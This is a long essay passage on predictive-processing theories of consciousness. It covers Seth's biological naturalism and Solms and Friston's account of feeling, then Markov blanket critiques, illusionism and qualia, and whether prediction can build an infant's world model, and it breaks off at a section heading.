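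In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth builds his argument on the contrast between seeing a cup and feeling dread. He describes the predictions behind emotion as instrumental inference, meant to keep a bodily quantity where it has to be. A system must be able to predict something to control it well, so he suggests that brains may have evolved to predict because prediction kept bodies alive. On this view, perception of the outside world uses machinery that originally evolved to regulate the body. An infant's body also needs this regulation from birth.

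Seth adds that a formless feeling of simply being alive may underlie all emotions and perceptions. *Only what is alive can be conscious* quotes a passage in which he claims only "the glimmers of an explanatory connection between life and consciousness".

That caution is justified. The argument gives a good reason why emotions feel good or bad, but its evolutionary claim is about the origin of prediction, and a mechanism can keep working without serving its original purpose. Feathers probably kept animals warm before any of them flew, but wings don't need to be warm to work. The basic feeling of being alive is also hard to test for, because anyone alert enough to describe it is probably experiencing other things as well. Some of Metzinger's meditators may come close to having that feeling alone, but they describe awareness itself, which need not be a feeling of life.

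The argument also needs an account of why people feel only some of the body's regulation. For example, the brain keeps adjusting blood pressure even under anaesthesia.

### Feeling as a change in expected uncertainty

Solms and Friston (2018) offer such an account in *How and Why Consciousness Arises*. Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist, had argued that feeling is a more basic form of consciousness than perception. He and Friston point out that an animal can reduce free energy by acting, by revising its estimates, and by adjusting the precision of its errors to match their actual size. They identify consciousness with this third process.

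With bell-shaped distributions and constants left out, the free energy of a single bodily signal is:

F = ½ (precision × error² − ln precision)

F is lowest on average when precision equals 1 divided by the average squared error. Suppose the walker's blood sugar usually stays within about 0.5 of its target, so the average squared error is 0.25. The best precision is then 4, and F averages ½ (1 − ln 4) = −0.19. If she gets lost with no food left, her brain expects errors of about 1, so the best precision falls to 1 and the expected F rises to 0.5. When she sees a café, the expected errors shrink again and the expected F returns to −0.19.

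For Solms and Friston, a rise in expected free energy feels bad and a fall feels good. (Expected free energy here is a simpler average than G, the quantity used to score plans.) The theory therefore predicts that she will feel relief when she sees the café, although her blood sugar hasn't changed. This fits ordinary life, where thirsty people also feel better within moments of drinking, well before the water has restored their blood to normal.

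A prisoner who knows that no food is coming has very little uncertainty, yet he doesn't feel good. Solms and Friston can answer this objection by saying that the errors measure distance from what the body needs, so someone who is certain to starve expects large errors. This answer works, but it makes "uncertainty" a misleading name for what he feels, which is closer to an expected failure to meet his needs.

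They also describe precision in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They link bad feeling to a fall in precision, but they treat the arousal that an unmet need triggers in the brain as a rise in precision. Both could happen at once, since they say that every signal has its own precision. A starving man might have little confidence in his plans while giving great weight to anything that smells of food. The theory would then need to state more exactly which of these changes he feels and how the brain combines them.

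Solms and Friston answer the problem of unfelt regulation more successfully. Sweating automatically cools an overheated animal, but only up to a point. Beyond that, the animal has to find shade or water, perhaps somewhere unfamiliar, where no fixed response is sure to work. In their view, feeling lets the animal judge from moment to moment whether its actions are helping. Similarly, people rarely notice the need for air until something stops them from meeting it, as when a swimmer has been under for too long. Like the minimal theory of Whyte and colleagues, this account connects consciousness with choice, but it starts from the need that makes a choice urgent.

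On this view, sights and sounds become conscious when arousal from bodily feeling extends to them, so that someone can "feel like this about that". Perceptual consciousness is then the process of resolving prediction errors, and it should fade when nothing changes. Solms and Friston cite a 1953 experiment in which images fixed in place on the retina disappeared from view, which fits their view. But cells in the eye also stop responding to constant light, which could explain the result without any theory of consciousness.

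Solms and Friston say they have specified sufficient conditions for feeling. But they concede that unfelt precision-weighted errors could conceivably do the same job, and reply that mammals didn't evolve that way. If the job could be done without feeling, describing the job isn't enough to explain the feeling. They also hold that the physical body and the feeling mind are two appearances of one process, as lightning and thunder are of an electrical discharge. Friston and others later developed this idea as Markovian monism.

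### Evidence from the brainstem

Solms supports his case with evidence from brain injuries as well as equations. The upper brainstem contains a network of cells that keeps the rest of the brain awake. Solms and Friston report that fairly small injuries to this network abolish consciousness, whereas even large injuries to the cortex remove only some aspects of it. They conclude that the cortex depends on the brainstem for consciousness, not the other way round.

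A sceptic could compare the brainstem to a television's power cable, which doesn't produce the picture even though cutting it blanks the screen. Solms and Friston reply with evidence that the brainstem affects what people feel as well as whether they are awake. Electrically stimulating the periaqueductal grey, a small region of the brainstem, produces some of the most intense feelings known. Antidepressants and antipsychotics act on chemical systems that originate in the brainstem. The insula is the part of the cortex that researchers most often connect with bodily feeling, yet a patient who had lost it on both sides still had feelings.

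Their most striking evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born with little or no cortex but still show a range of basic emotions in response to suitable events. Animals show more emotion after experimenters remove their cortex.

This makes the power-cable comparison look too simple, but it doesn't settle whether the brainstem can produce experience by itself, because the children cannot describe what they feel and many of them keep some cortical tissue. Their smiling and crying might occur without experience, as reflexes do. The evidence for the minimal theory came mostly from people who could report what they saw, so the two bodies of work may be measuring different things. Showing that feeling arises in the brainstem would tell us its location, but it would support the theory about precision only if experimenters could also show that the relevant cells track expected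 failures to meet bodily needs.

### Confidence in one's own control

Deane, a philosopher, agrees that feeling is fundamental but connects it with agency. Critics had objected that predictive processing can't be used to determine which systems other than awake humans are conscious. Deane answers that a system has experience when it infers how well its own actions will bring about the outcomes it needs, over periods from a fraction of a second to months. Deane calls this inference "subjective valuation", and in technical terms it is an estimate of the precision of the system's model of action.

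Someone learning a difficult piano piece might expect to make fewer mistakes each day. If she improves more slowly than expected, she feels frustrated, and the frustration pushes her towards something she can do better. She becomes less confident about this piece, but her general sense of being able to get things done may be unaffected. Deane suggests that this general sense fails in depersonalisation, a condition in which people feel detached from themselves and the world looks flat. On this account, the brain infers that it has lost control in general, so nothing seems to invite action.

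The proposal implies that some animals are more likely to have experience than others. To know what its actions achieve, an animal must distinguish changes it causes from changes that happen anyway. The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, can suppress reflexes that its own movements would otherwise trigger. But a hungry worm just moves about more, at random, while hungry rodents, ants and bees return to places where they have found food. Bats compare their calls with the returning echoes to work out where objects are and how they are moving. Deane concludes that nematodes are unlikely to have experience and treats the more complex animals as better candidates.

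Some drug experiences seem to be a counterexample, because people who take the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT sometimes report vivid experience without any self. "There was no me," one wrote. Deane replies that the drug makes the results of actions so unpredictable that the brain stops treating itself as a cause of what happens. In Deane's view, the brain still evaluates how much control it has, and this evaluation produces the bliss or terror that people describe.

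This reply is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to test, because both confidence in control and the conclusion that there is no control count as experience. To find evidence against Deane, researchers would need someone who was conscious while her brain was making no such evaluation, and they don't yet know how to tell when that evaluation has stopped. Machines also pose a difficulty. A delivery drone can estimate whether it will reach its destination, detect that a headwind is slowing it more than expected, and switch to a shorter route. Deane requires evaluation at many levels, which the drone lacks, but engineers could add levels. A defender might say instead that nothing matters to the drone because it has no life to lose, but would then need to explain what makes something a self with needs of its own.

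### Markov blankets

Solms and Friston base their account on the Markov blanket, the boundary that also appears in the inner screen model. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates two other sets, the inside and the outside. Given the state of the blanket, neither side provides further information about the other.

Imagine a bacterium in water where sugar is equally likely to be plentiful or scarce. A receptor on its surface switches on 90% of the time when sugar is plentiful and 10% of the time when it is scarce. A chemical inside the cell rises 80% of the time when the receptor is on and 10% of the time when it is off. The chance that the chemical rises is therefore:

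- with plentiful sugar, 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73
- with scarce sugar, 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

So the inside of the cell carries information about the water. But once an observer knows that the receptor is on, the chance is 0.8 whether sugar is plentiful or scarce, so the receptor screens off the inside of the cell from the water.

Solms and Friston divide the blanket into sensory states, such as the receptor, and active states, such as the bacterium's swimming movements. The outside affects the inside only through sensory states, and the inside affects the outside only through active ones. Friston argues that if a system with such a boundary persists instead of dissolving into its surroundings, its inside will behave as if it were inferring what lies outside and acting to keep itself within its preferred range. Solms and Friston call the blanket a minimal condition for both life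 and selfhood, but they say that not everything with a blanket feels. In their view, a protozoan has something that plays the role of feeling, but they don't claim that it feels as people do.

### The governor on a steam engine

But many lifeless things fit the same description. James Watt's governor kept steam engines running at a steady speed. The engine turned a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine ran too fast, the balls swung outwards and a linkage closed the steam valve. When the engine slowed, the balls dropped and the valve opened. In 2020 Manuel Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Jelle Bruineberg wrote equations that describe the governor as having a generative model of the engine and minimising prediction error. They concluded that the model is implicit, in that an observer attributes it to the device, and that a description which fits almost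 anything may explain little about minds.

If a governor minimises free energy and feels nothing, minimising free energy isn't enough for feeling. Solms, Friston and Deane can accept this, since each adds a further condition. But the example also threatens their shared assumption that the brain really has a target, a model and a precision, because the mathematics alone doesn't distinguish a system that has these from one that only behaves as though it did.

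Bruineberg and colleagues made a related objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced Markov blankets to work out which variables in a statistical model one can ignore. If a simple weather model makes tomorrow's weather depend only on today's, then today's weather is a blanket between yesterday's and tomorrow's, though it isn't a physical boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that writers on the free energy principle moved from this use to treating blankets as physical boundaries of organisms. They call the two ideas "Pearl blankets" and "Friston blankets", and say that the second needs philosophical premises beyond the mathematics.

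Solms and Friston use the Markov blanket to say whose feeling it is. But where a Pearl blanket lies depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the boundaries of selves were set that way, whether a pain belonged to one subject or two could depend on a scientist's choice of model, which is hard to believe. A defender could answer that Friston's blankets concern actual causal influences, and that a cell membrane does stand between the cell and the water. That answer is reasonable for a cell but less clearly so for a brain, which has no single membrane between its sensing parts and the rest. It also relies on causal facts about the organism, which are the kind of further premise that Bruineberg and colleagues asked for.

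Friston returned to the issue in an exchange about the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff's book *The Idealized Mind* (2025). Kirchhoff argues that the brain performs inference only in an idealised description, as a physicist might describe a cow as a sphere. Friston, in *The Physics of ‘As If’*, replies that an "as if" description can be exact. An astronomer who treats the moon as a spherical body with only a position and a velocity makes no error about its orbit, though someone planning a landing needs to know about the craters. He says "as if" inference likewise describes the brain exactly at the scale of large groups of neurons.

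This is a good answer to the objection that the description is only approximate, but it doesn't answer the objection that the description fits too many systems, because a description of the governor could also be exact. Friston says that the mathematical equivalence "lends itself to multiple interpretations". An exact description of neurons as making inferences is therefore compatible with an equally exact description of them as cells exchanging signals, and we can't tell from either one whether the brain feels anything.

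### Does the body have to be alive?

If a hungry animal feels and an engine governor doesn't, some difference between them must explain why. It may be the animal's organisation, since the animal has many competing needs, a deep model of its own actions and a reason to choose between them. Or it may be that the animal is alive. If organisation is what matters, a robot with the same organisation would feel too.

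Seth defends the second possibility, that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He calls this view biological naturalism. He opposes computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. Functionalists commonly argue for their view by imagining that a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour never changes, and it seems odd to suppose that her experience would fade along the way.

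Seth doubts that anyone could make such parts. Neurons communicate partly through nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Some neurons also appear to fire partly to clear away damaging chemicals produced by their own metabolism. A silicon part has no such chemicals to clear, so nothing would trigger it to fire at those moments unless engineers also imitated the metabolism. A brain, unlike a computer, can't be cleanly divided into a program and the machine that runs it. Seth adds that simulating a process often doesn't produce it. For example, a computer simulation of a storm doesn't produce rain.

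Seth's positive argument starts from the way living things make themselves. Unlike a car factory, which produces cars rather than itself, a cell continually rebuilds its own parts and the membrane around them, a process biologists call autopoiesis. Seth thinks the regulation that shapes human emotion extends down to this self-production, and he uses the free energy principle to connect the two. Reichert points out in *Is biology necessary for consciousness?* that Seth suggests the free energy involved in metabolism and in perception is in some physical sense the same thing. This is the weakest step in the argument, because variational free energy measures how badly a model accounts for its input, whereas thermodynamic free energy measures the capacity to do work. Solms and Friston cite an argument that brains with simpler models also use less energy, but two quantities can fall together without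 being the same.

Seth took the case to a wider audience in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (Seth, Block and Tononi, 2026), published in *Nature*. According to *Unconscious by default?* (Fleming, 2026), the article argues that intelligence differs from consciousness, that computational functionalism is open to challenge, and that several theories make consciousness depend on what a system is made of. It concludes that silicon-based AI is unlikely to become conscious however intelligent it gets, and that researchers should assume by default that it isn't conscious. The three authors can share this conclusion without agreeing that consciousness requires life. Tononi's integrated information theory requires a certain causal structure, which a machine with unusual hardware might have without being alive.

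Steve Fleming, a cognitive neuroscientist, disputes the first reason. The article defines intelligence as performing functions. Any ability that researchers could measure in a machine then counts as intelligence, so no measurement could count as evidence of consciousness. Yet scientists study human consciousness by measuring functions, such as how widely information spreads through the brain and how well people judge their own accuracy. Fleming and the philosopher Nicholas Shea also ask why consciousness should be the only capacity that needs biology. Perhaps planning and imagination need it too, or engineers could reproduce whatever biology contributes.

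Seth has part of an answer. He accepts that some forms of intelligence may depend on biology, but says that a good enough simulation of planning *is* planning, because planning is something a system does. He thinks experience is different. Functionalists deny this difference, so it can't serve as a neutral starting point. Fleming's comparison of consciousness with life, which Seth also draws, has a similar weakness. Fleming suspects that the idea of experience separate from function will be abandoned, like the "vital spark" that people once thought living things contained. But biologists abandoned the spark by explaining what organisms do, and experience may not be something an organism does.

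Reichert, who has worked in computational neuroscience, objects that Seth's arguments support uncertainty about conscious AI, not the conclusion that it is unlikely. He doesn't claim that functionalism is true. Brains differ from computers in many ways, and Seth has to show that the differences matter for experience. Reichert asks why it should matter, for example, that an animal's cells regenerate. If a body is necessary, robots can have bodies. Seth also doesn't think that all living things are conscious, so he needs some further feature to separate people from yeast, and that feature may turn out to be a form of organisation that a machine could share.

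Reichert is right about the logic. Seth could add that every creature we have good reason to think conscious is alive, but those creatures also have brains that model the world and choose actions. Since life and this kind of organisation have always come together, we can't tell from the pattern which one matters for consciousness. Seth's best reply to the question about regeneration is that an organism has something at stake at every level, from the whole body to each cell, while a robot that protects its battery could be switched off for a year and restarted unharmed. This real difference explains why an animal has to keep regulating itself, but not yet why that regulation should be felt.

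### What evidence could decide it

Experiments could test whether feelings change with the quantities these theories name. Researchers could keep volunteers equally hungry and vary only how sure they are that food is coming. Solms and Friston should expect the more confident volunteers to feel better. Researchers could also give people the same painful heat with or without a button they believe will stop it. Deane should expect belief in control to change the feeling. Positive results would support these accounts of what feelings are like, but they would not show that life is necessary for experience, since every volunteer is alive.

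Seth proposes measuring informational closure, which bears more directly on life. A level of description is informationally closed if knowing the finer details doesn't improve predictions at that level. For example, someone who knows the state of a chess program can predict its next move without knowing the temperature of the chip. If neuroscientists could predict neural firing from earlier firing, and adding data on metabolism didn't improve their predictions, this would weaken Seth's claim that the brain's activity is inseparable from its biology. If metabolism did improve the predictions, a silicon copy based only on firing would behave differently from the original. This would be a serious problem for the replacement argument, though a functionalist could respond by adding metabolism to the functions to copy.

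The most direct test would be to carry out the replacement. Suppose surgeons replaced the brainstem cells that regulate hunger with electronic ones, and the patient said that hunger felt the same as before. Functionalists would take this as strong support for their view. Seth could answer, as he does about the thought experiment, that her experience might have changed without her noticing, and that the new parts might lead her to say the same words either way. But if nothing a patient said or did could count against biological naturalism, the view would be untestable. Its supporters would do better to predict some difference in advance, such as a loss of flexibility when an unfamiliar need arises.

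Conclusions about machine consciousness depend heavily on which level of description people think matters. Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth, distinguish five: behaviour, computation, internal causal structure, the organism, and the organism together with its environment. Their statistical model combines someone's confidence in each level with the evidence about a given system. For current language models, it produced results from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions. They present this range as a demonstration of how much the assumptions matter, and warn against reading it as an estimate of the probability that the models are conscious. They also found that evidence about a system's fine-grained organisation counts for more than evidence about its outward behaviour, so measurements like Seth's could change the result more than any conversation with a chatbot.

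## The belief in an inner feel as itself a prediction

The theories discussed so far are attempts to identify what turns prediction into experience. Some philosophers doubt that anything does, and think prediction can instead explain why people are so sure they have an inner feel that science can't account for.

In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) calls this task the meta-problem: explaining why people think there is a hard problem. People say, for example, that they can't see how a brain process could be a pain. Chalmers counts explaining such remarks, and the judgements behind them, among the easy problems because brains produce them. But the explanation mustn't mention experience. If it said that people find pain mysterious because they notice that it is mysterious, the pain itself would still need explaining.

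### What makes a baby cute

A baby's face is cute because of how people react to it, yet cuteness seems to belong to the baby in the way its weight does. In *Bayesian expectations*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2015) uses prediction to explain why cuteness seems to be a property of the baby.

A man walks up to a crib, and the baby's round face gives him an urge to cuddle it. His brain was already expecting the urge, because it predicts his own reactions as well as the outside world, since what he does next greatly affects his wellbeing. When the urge arrives, there is no prediction error, and the brain takes this as confirmation that the baby has the property it expected. For Dennett, experiencing a baby as cute is nothing more than this process. Without the prediction about himself, the man might still reach into the crib, but he couldn't notice the cuteness or mention it.

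Dennett treats sweetness and colour in a similar way, and also discusses afterimages. Someone who stares at a flag printed in the wrong colours and then looks at a white wall may seem to see a red stripe. Dennett thinks the brain has only judged that there is a red stripe, and that there is none on the wall or in the mind. He compares the brain to a military drone that checks its video for red crosses to avoid firing on hospitals. The drone works directly on the numbers from its camera, so it doesn't need a screen that displays them in red. In his view, the brain likewise doesn't need qualia, the philosophers' term for felt qualities such as the redness of red.

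Dennett also cites an illusion called colour phi. A red disc flashes on the left, then a green disc on the right, and people see one disc that moves across and turns green on the way. The brain has no information about the green disc before it appears, so it must fill in the middle of the movement afterwards. Dennett concludes that the brain's access to the information comes first and the apparent experience results from it, which reverses the usual view.

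This shows that the brain does a lot of processing before it settles what someone seems to see. But a believer in qualia can accept that and say that the finished result is felt. The drone doesn't settle the question either, because it detects red and presumably feels nothing, and that contrast between detecting and feeling is what puzzles people. Dennett's best answer is that the drone doesn't predict its own reactions. Chalmers adds that many people stopped believing in pictures inside the head long ago and still find experience just as puzzling.

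### Bayesing qualia

In *Bayesing Qualia*, Clark, Friston and Wilkinson (2019) give a more detailed account of how a predicting brain could come to find its own states mysterious. Suppose a woman sees an apple in a shop window. The lowest level of her brain's hierarchy receives signals from a huge number of receptors, and a level near the top holds the hypothesis that there is an apple in the window. Somewhere in between, her brain infers something like "red and round, over there", which summarises the signals.

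Her brain can be much surer of this mid-level hypothesis than of the apple. As an illustration, the signals might be 1,000 times more probable if the patch is red than if it is green. With even prior odds, Bayes' rule then gives red a probability of 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. But if shops display wax apples as often as real ones, and the two look the same, those signals leave the probability of a real apple at 0.5.

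If she can think about her own states, she can notice this difference. The apple might be wax, or she might be dreaming, but she is still sure of its red, round look. Clark and colleagues say this leads her to separate her experience from the world. She can't trace how her brain reached the mid-level hypothesis, so it seems to her like raw data from which she works out everything else. She comes to think of it as special and irreducible, and wonders how it could fit into a physical world. Clark says that a robot able to reason like this might invent a hard problem of its own and start to find dualism attractive.

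In *An analysis*, a commentary on Dennett, David Baßler explains that the red would also seem to have no parts because a generative model simply posits such a property to predict a lower-level pattern, without building it out of simpler properties. People can find new structure in a quality once they learn to make finer distinctions, as wine tasters do. In his reply, *How our belief in qualia evolved, and why we care so much*, Dennett welcomed this explanation of what he calls our deluded belief in qualia.

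### How much can certainty explain?

Clark and colleagues adapted their account from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz. The standard form of Bayes' rule starts from evidence that the system treats as certain, but the senses never make it certain that there is an apple in the window. Schwarz proposes in *Imaginary Foundations* (2018) that a well-designed agent would add an "imaginary" dimension to the possibilities it considers. Its senses would make it certain of propositions in that dimension, and it could then use these as evidence about the world. He argues in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* that agents built this way would be puzzled about consciousness even in a purely physical world.

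Clark and colleagues suggest that the brain's processing stops just short of full certainty, even though the person reports being completely sure. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can change a probability of exactly 1, so a brain that reached it could never revise its answer.

The philosopher François Kammerer, in *Certainty and our sense of acquaintance with experiences*, doubts that certainty explains why experience seems mysterious. He describes a blindfolded student at an initiation who expects a razor at his throat. The student feels an icicle, judges that he is in pain, and a second later realises that he only felt cold. So people sometimes take back judgements about their own experience. They may still be nearly certain of those judgements, but they are also nearly certain of their own names and don't find those mysterious.

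Kammerer also argues that being certain of something wouldn't make it seem directly present. He imagines someone who wakes up completely convinced that there is intelligent life on Mars, with no idea why. That person would bet their life on it, but wouldn't feel that the Martians were there in front of them. He finds something similar in people with delusions. One patient with Capgras syndrome, the conviction that an impostor has replaced a relative, admitted that the story would be extremely hard to believe if someone else told it.

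These are good objections to certainty as the whole explanation, but Clark and colleagues' account includes more than certainty. If the woman learns that the apple is wax, she stops believing that it is an apple but still believes that it looked red and round. She has no similar belief to fall back on if she turns out to be wrong about her name. The conviction about Martians also lacks the mid-level sensory detail that might make an experience seem concrete.

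The weaker part of their account is the step from "I can't see how this arose" to "this can't be physical". Chalmers points out that most people have no idea how their computers work, yet the computers don't seem non-physical to them. People also know immediately that they believe Paris is in France, and they find this belief far less mysterious than pain, even though they have no access to the brain processes behind it. Lack of access doesn't distinguish sensory states from such beliefs, so it can't explain the puzzle on its own.

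### Real qualia or none

Clark has endorsed two readings of this account. The conclusion of *Bayesing Qualia*, which he co-wrote, calls the account "realist in that it identifies qualia with distinctive mid-level sensory states". On this reading, the woman does have a quale of red, which is an inference her brain has made. Her only mistake is to take it for raw data.

In a talk the same year, Clark called his view illusionist and said, "The thing that I don't think is real is qualia." Illusionism, as the philosopher Keith Frankish named it, is the view that phenomenal consciousness is a kind of introspective illusion. On this reading, the mid-level state exists, but nothing has the felt quality the woman attributes to it.

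The disagreement is partly about words, since both readings give the brain the same states and no extra ingredient. But the choice between them matters for the hard problem. Chalmers argues that the problem arises as soon as there is something it is like to see the apple, even if experience is physical and reducible. Calling the quale a mid-level inference then doesn't explain why that inference is felt when so many others in the brain are not. To get rid of the question, Clark would have to deny that there is anything it is like to see the apple, a position Chalmers calls strong illusionism.

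### Generative entanglement

Clark doesn't think consciousness is only a mistaken belief. In *Consciousness as generative entanglement* (2019), he tries to use predictive processing to explain why experiences seem just the way they do, and he considers when a creature would infer that it had qualia and start to find them puzzling. A later paper, *Expecting some action*, uses "generative entanglements" for the mechanisms that distinguish creatures whose predictions about the world are bound up with their possible actions and bodily needs.

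An experiment that Clark describes illustrates such entanglement. People who are led to think that their hearts are beating faster than they really are become more likely to judge a neutral face to be anxious or angry. Their brains treat signals from the heart as further evidence about the face. Clark adds that if a creature plans far enough ahead, its model must also represent the creature itself as one of the causes. He regards all this as real, and as much of what makes human consciousness what it is.

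So he can point to differences between the woman and Dennett's drone beyond her false beliefs about herself. The apple may look appetising to her because her model combines its colour with her hunger and her chance of getting it. But these are differences in organisation, which engineers could build into a robot.

### Simulating a brain that faces the problem

If puzzlement about consciousness comes from the way a brain models itself, a simulated brain should be puzzled too. Chalmers reports a very small attempt at this by Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris. They used a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from premises, to build a software agent whose statements resemble human reports about experience in certain respects. The agent is so simple that most people would deny it is conscious. It shows that a system can make such statements without, as far as anyone can tell, having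 any experience.

Critics complain that no current theory would let someone who had never seen colour deduce what blue looks like. The preprint *Predictive Processing and the Epistemological Hypothesis* proposes that such a theory might imply what blue looks like even though human brains are unable to work out the implication. According to the preprint, a theory of consciousness based on predictive processing predicts that we would have this limitation. The preprint outlines a way to test the idea and suggests that predictive processing may already have the resources to simulate a brain facing the hard problem.

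Suppose researchers gave a simulated brain a complete description of its own workings, and it still couldn't deduce what its state for blue was like. That would weaken the argument that a theory must be incomplete if people can't deduce from it what seeing blue is like. But the simulated brain would also fail if the theory left something out, so its failure wouldn't show that the theory was complete.

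### Ghosts and tables

The strongest objection to the approach is that it would apply equally well to something that talked about its experience but had none. Clark expects Chalmers to say that a robot built to these plans might fool us, and in a sense even itself, into thinking it was conscious while feeling nothing. If the same explanation applies to both a woman with toothache and a machine that only claims to have one, it doesn't explain her pain.

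Clark replies that once we have explained perception, the role of the body and the judgement that there is a hard problem, "you've solved all there is to solve". The argument for this resembles the argument against ghosts. Dennett recalls that in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge tells Marley's ghost that it may be just an undigested bit of beef. If indigestion fully explains why Scrooge sees Marley, there is no reason to look for a ghost as well. Similarly, if the brain's self-model fully explains why people believe in an inner feel, they would believe in it whether or not it existed, and it would be a strange coincidence if they were right.

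Chalmers takes this argument seriously but thinks it proves too little. A neuroscientist could explain why someone believes there is a table in the room by describing only the believer's brain activity, without mentioning the table. Yet the table caused that activity, and the belief is true. Experience could likewise be part of the process that produces people's judgements about it, even if a description of that process in terms of predictions and errors never mentions experience.

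So explaining the judgement isn't enough to establish illusionism. Experience must also play no part in producing the judgement. The realist reading of *Bayesing Qualia* can explain why the woman is right when she says that she sees red, because it takes qualia to be mid-level states that lead her to say so. It still has to explain why those states are felt.

### What each side has to accept

A strong illusionist has to accept that nobody has ever felt pain in the ordinary sense. On this view, when someone has toothache, her brain registers damage, evaluates it as bad and prepares to respond, and her model of herself wrongly represents this as a feeling. Chalmers thinks this is obviously false, because people do feel pain. An illusionist can reply that the theory predicts he will find it obvious. Chalmers agrees that it does, but his evidence is the pain itself, not his conviction that he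 feels it. The illusionist won't accept that as evidence, so the argument goes no further. Illusionists also have to explain why many people can accept that colours aren't in objects in the way they seem to be, while hardly anyone can accept a similar claim about pain.

Realists must accept that science may fully explain their conviction without mentioning experience. They then need to show that experience and the conviction go together for a reason. Chalmers argues that whatever mechanism a theory of consciousness identifies with experience should also help explain why people say they have it, and he uses this as a test for such theories. Aksyuk (2023), in *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures*, tries to meet this test. The paper proposes that people are conscious of whatever the brain is binding together as a newly discovered cause, such as an unexpected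 car that is red, loud and on the left, and that what they call experience is the way this learning system models its own functioning.

The test is harder for Seth's biological naturalism to pass. If a silicon copy of a person could behave exactly as she does, it would make the same remarks about its inner life, and being alive would seem to have little to do with why she makes them. His doubts that anyone could build such a copy therefore matter a great deal to his position. If he is right, life may help to produce her judgements about her inner life.

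## Whether prediction can build an infant's world model

Pennartz, Safron and Laukkonen all tie experience to a rich model of the world, which a brain is supposed to learn from its prediction errors. Infants are the natural test of whether it can. A newborn can't know much about cups and cupboards, but by the age of two she knows that a cup behind a cupboard door is still there, that a cup will fall if she lets go of it, and roughly what her father will say if she drops one.

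There is now good evidence that infants' brains predict, some of it from babies less than three days old. It is much less clear that prediction gives them a world model, or that it could do so without much already in place at birth.

### Grabbing at air

Köster, Kayhan and colleagues (2020), in *Making Sense of the World*, argue that reducing prediction error explains several things infants do that psychologists used to study separately, such as picking up patterns, staring at odd events and trying things out. In their example, an infant reaches for a ball where she expects it to be, but it has rolled on and she misses. She can revise her idea of how the ball behaves, or move her arm to where it has gone. She may also learn more generally that this ball is too fast for her.

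The classic evidence that infants pick up patterns comes from Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport. In 1996 they played eight-month-olds two minutes of synthetic speech made of four invented words, such as "bidaku", run together in random order without pauses. Within a word, the next syllable was always the same, so "da" always followed "bi". At the end of a word, any of the other three words could come next, so each possible next syllable had about a 1/3 chance. Afterwards the infants heard the words again, along with strings of the same syllables in a new order. They listened to the new strings for 8.85 seconds on average and to the words for 7.97. The difference was less than a second, but with 24 infants it was reliable.

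A learner that only tried to predict the next syllable would discover the words as a by-product. On the logarithmic measure of surprise used earlier, a syllable inside a word scores −ln 1 = 0 and one at a boundary scores −ln(1/3) ≈ 1.1, so peaks in surprise mark where words begin. But a learner could also find the words without predicting anything, by counting which syllables occur together or memorising chunks it has heard several times. Predictive processing requires Saffran's result, but so do several other theories of learning.

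*More efficient formation of longer-term representations for word forms at birth* comes closer to showing forecasting. It reports that newborns learned word-like items from a short exposure and used them to predict the syllables that followed. The paper suggests that predictive processing is innate, though newborns have already heard muffled speech in the womb for weeks.

Kicking gives better evidence that infants model causes. Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a mobile to infants' feet and found that from the age of two months they kicked more when their kicks moved it. When she disconnected the mobile, they kicked even harder. Köster and colleagues describe a simulated infant that learned only by having its successful movements strengthened. It also kicked more while the mobile was connected, but it didn't kick harder once it was disconnected. They conclude that real infants take their kicks to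 cause the movement, and kick harder to make the mobile move as they predicted.

It was worth checking whether a simpler mechanism would be enough, but one simulation can't rule out every mechanism of that type. Animals that have learned to press a lever for food often press harder for a while when the food stops, and psychologists explain this without assuming that the animals have a model of the lever.

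### How a hidden ball comes to exist

Suppose an infant watches a ball roll behind a screen 30 centimetres wide at 20 centimetres a second and come out on the other side 1.5 seconds later. She starts out assigning a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that something she can't see has gone, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that it is still there.

If the ball is still there, it should come out on time perhaps nine times in ten, since balls sometimes get stuck. If it has gone, a ball should appear at that place and moment only by coincidence, say one time in ten. Each reappearance is therefore nine times as probable if the ball persists, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of persistence by nine.

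| Reappearances seen so far | Probability that the ball persists | Predicted chance that it comes out next time | Surprise if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.12 |

The infant could improve her predictions nearly as much by learning only that when a ball vanishes on the left, a ball appears on the right 1.5 seconds later. If someone swaps the screen for one 60 centimetres wide, this rule still predicts a ball after 1.5 seconds, while a model that tracks the hidden ball's position and speed predicts it after 3. The model also predicts what she will see if she leans round the screen and what her hand will touch if she reaches behind it.

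The best argument that prediction leads to a world model is that infants keep meeting new situations, and a simple model predicts these more accurately than a collection of habits. Without a model, an infant would need a separate habit for every screen, speed and viewpoint to predict when a ball that rolls behind a screen will reappear. An infant who represents the ball as still existing behind the screen can use that one model in every case.

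But the example assumes much of what the infant would need to learn. She already had the hypothesis that the ball persists, and Bayes' rule only raised its probability. She also already had the concepts of ball, screen and position. *Structure Learning in Predictive Processing Needs Revision* makes the same objection to recent explanations of how brains acquire their models, arguing that they present adjusting the numbers in an existing structure as discovering the structure.

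### A response to a picture that never came

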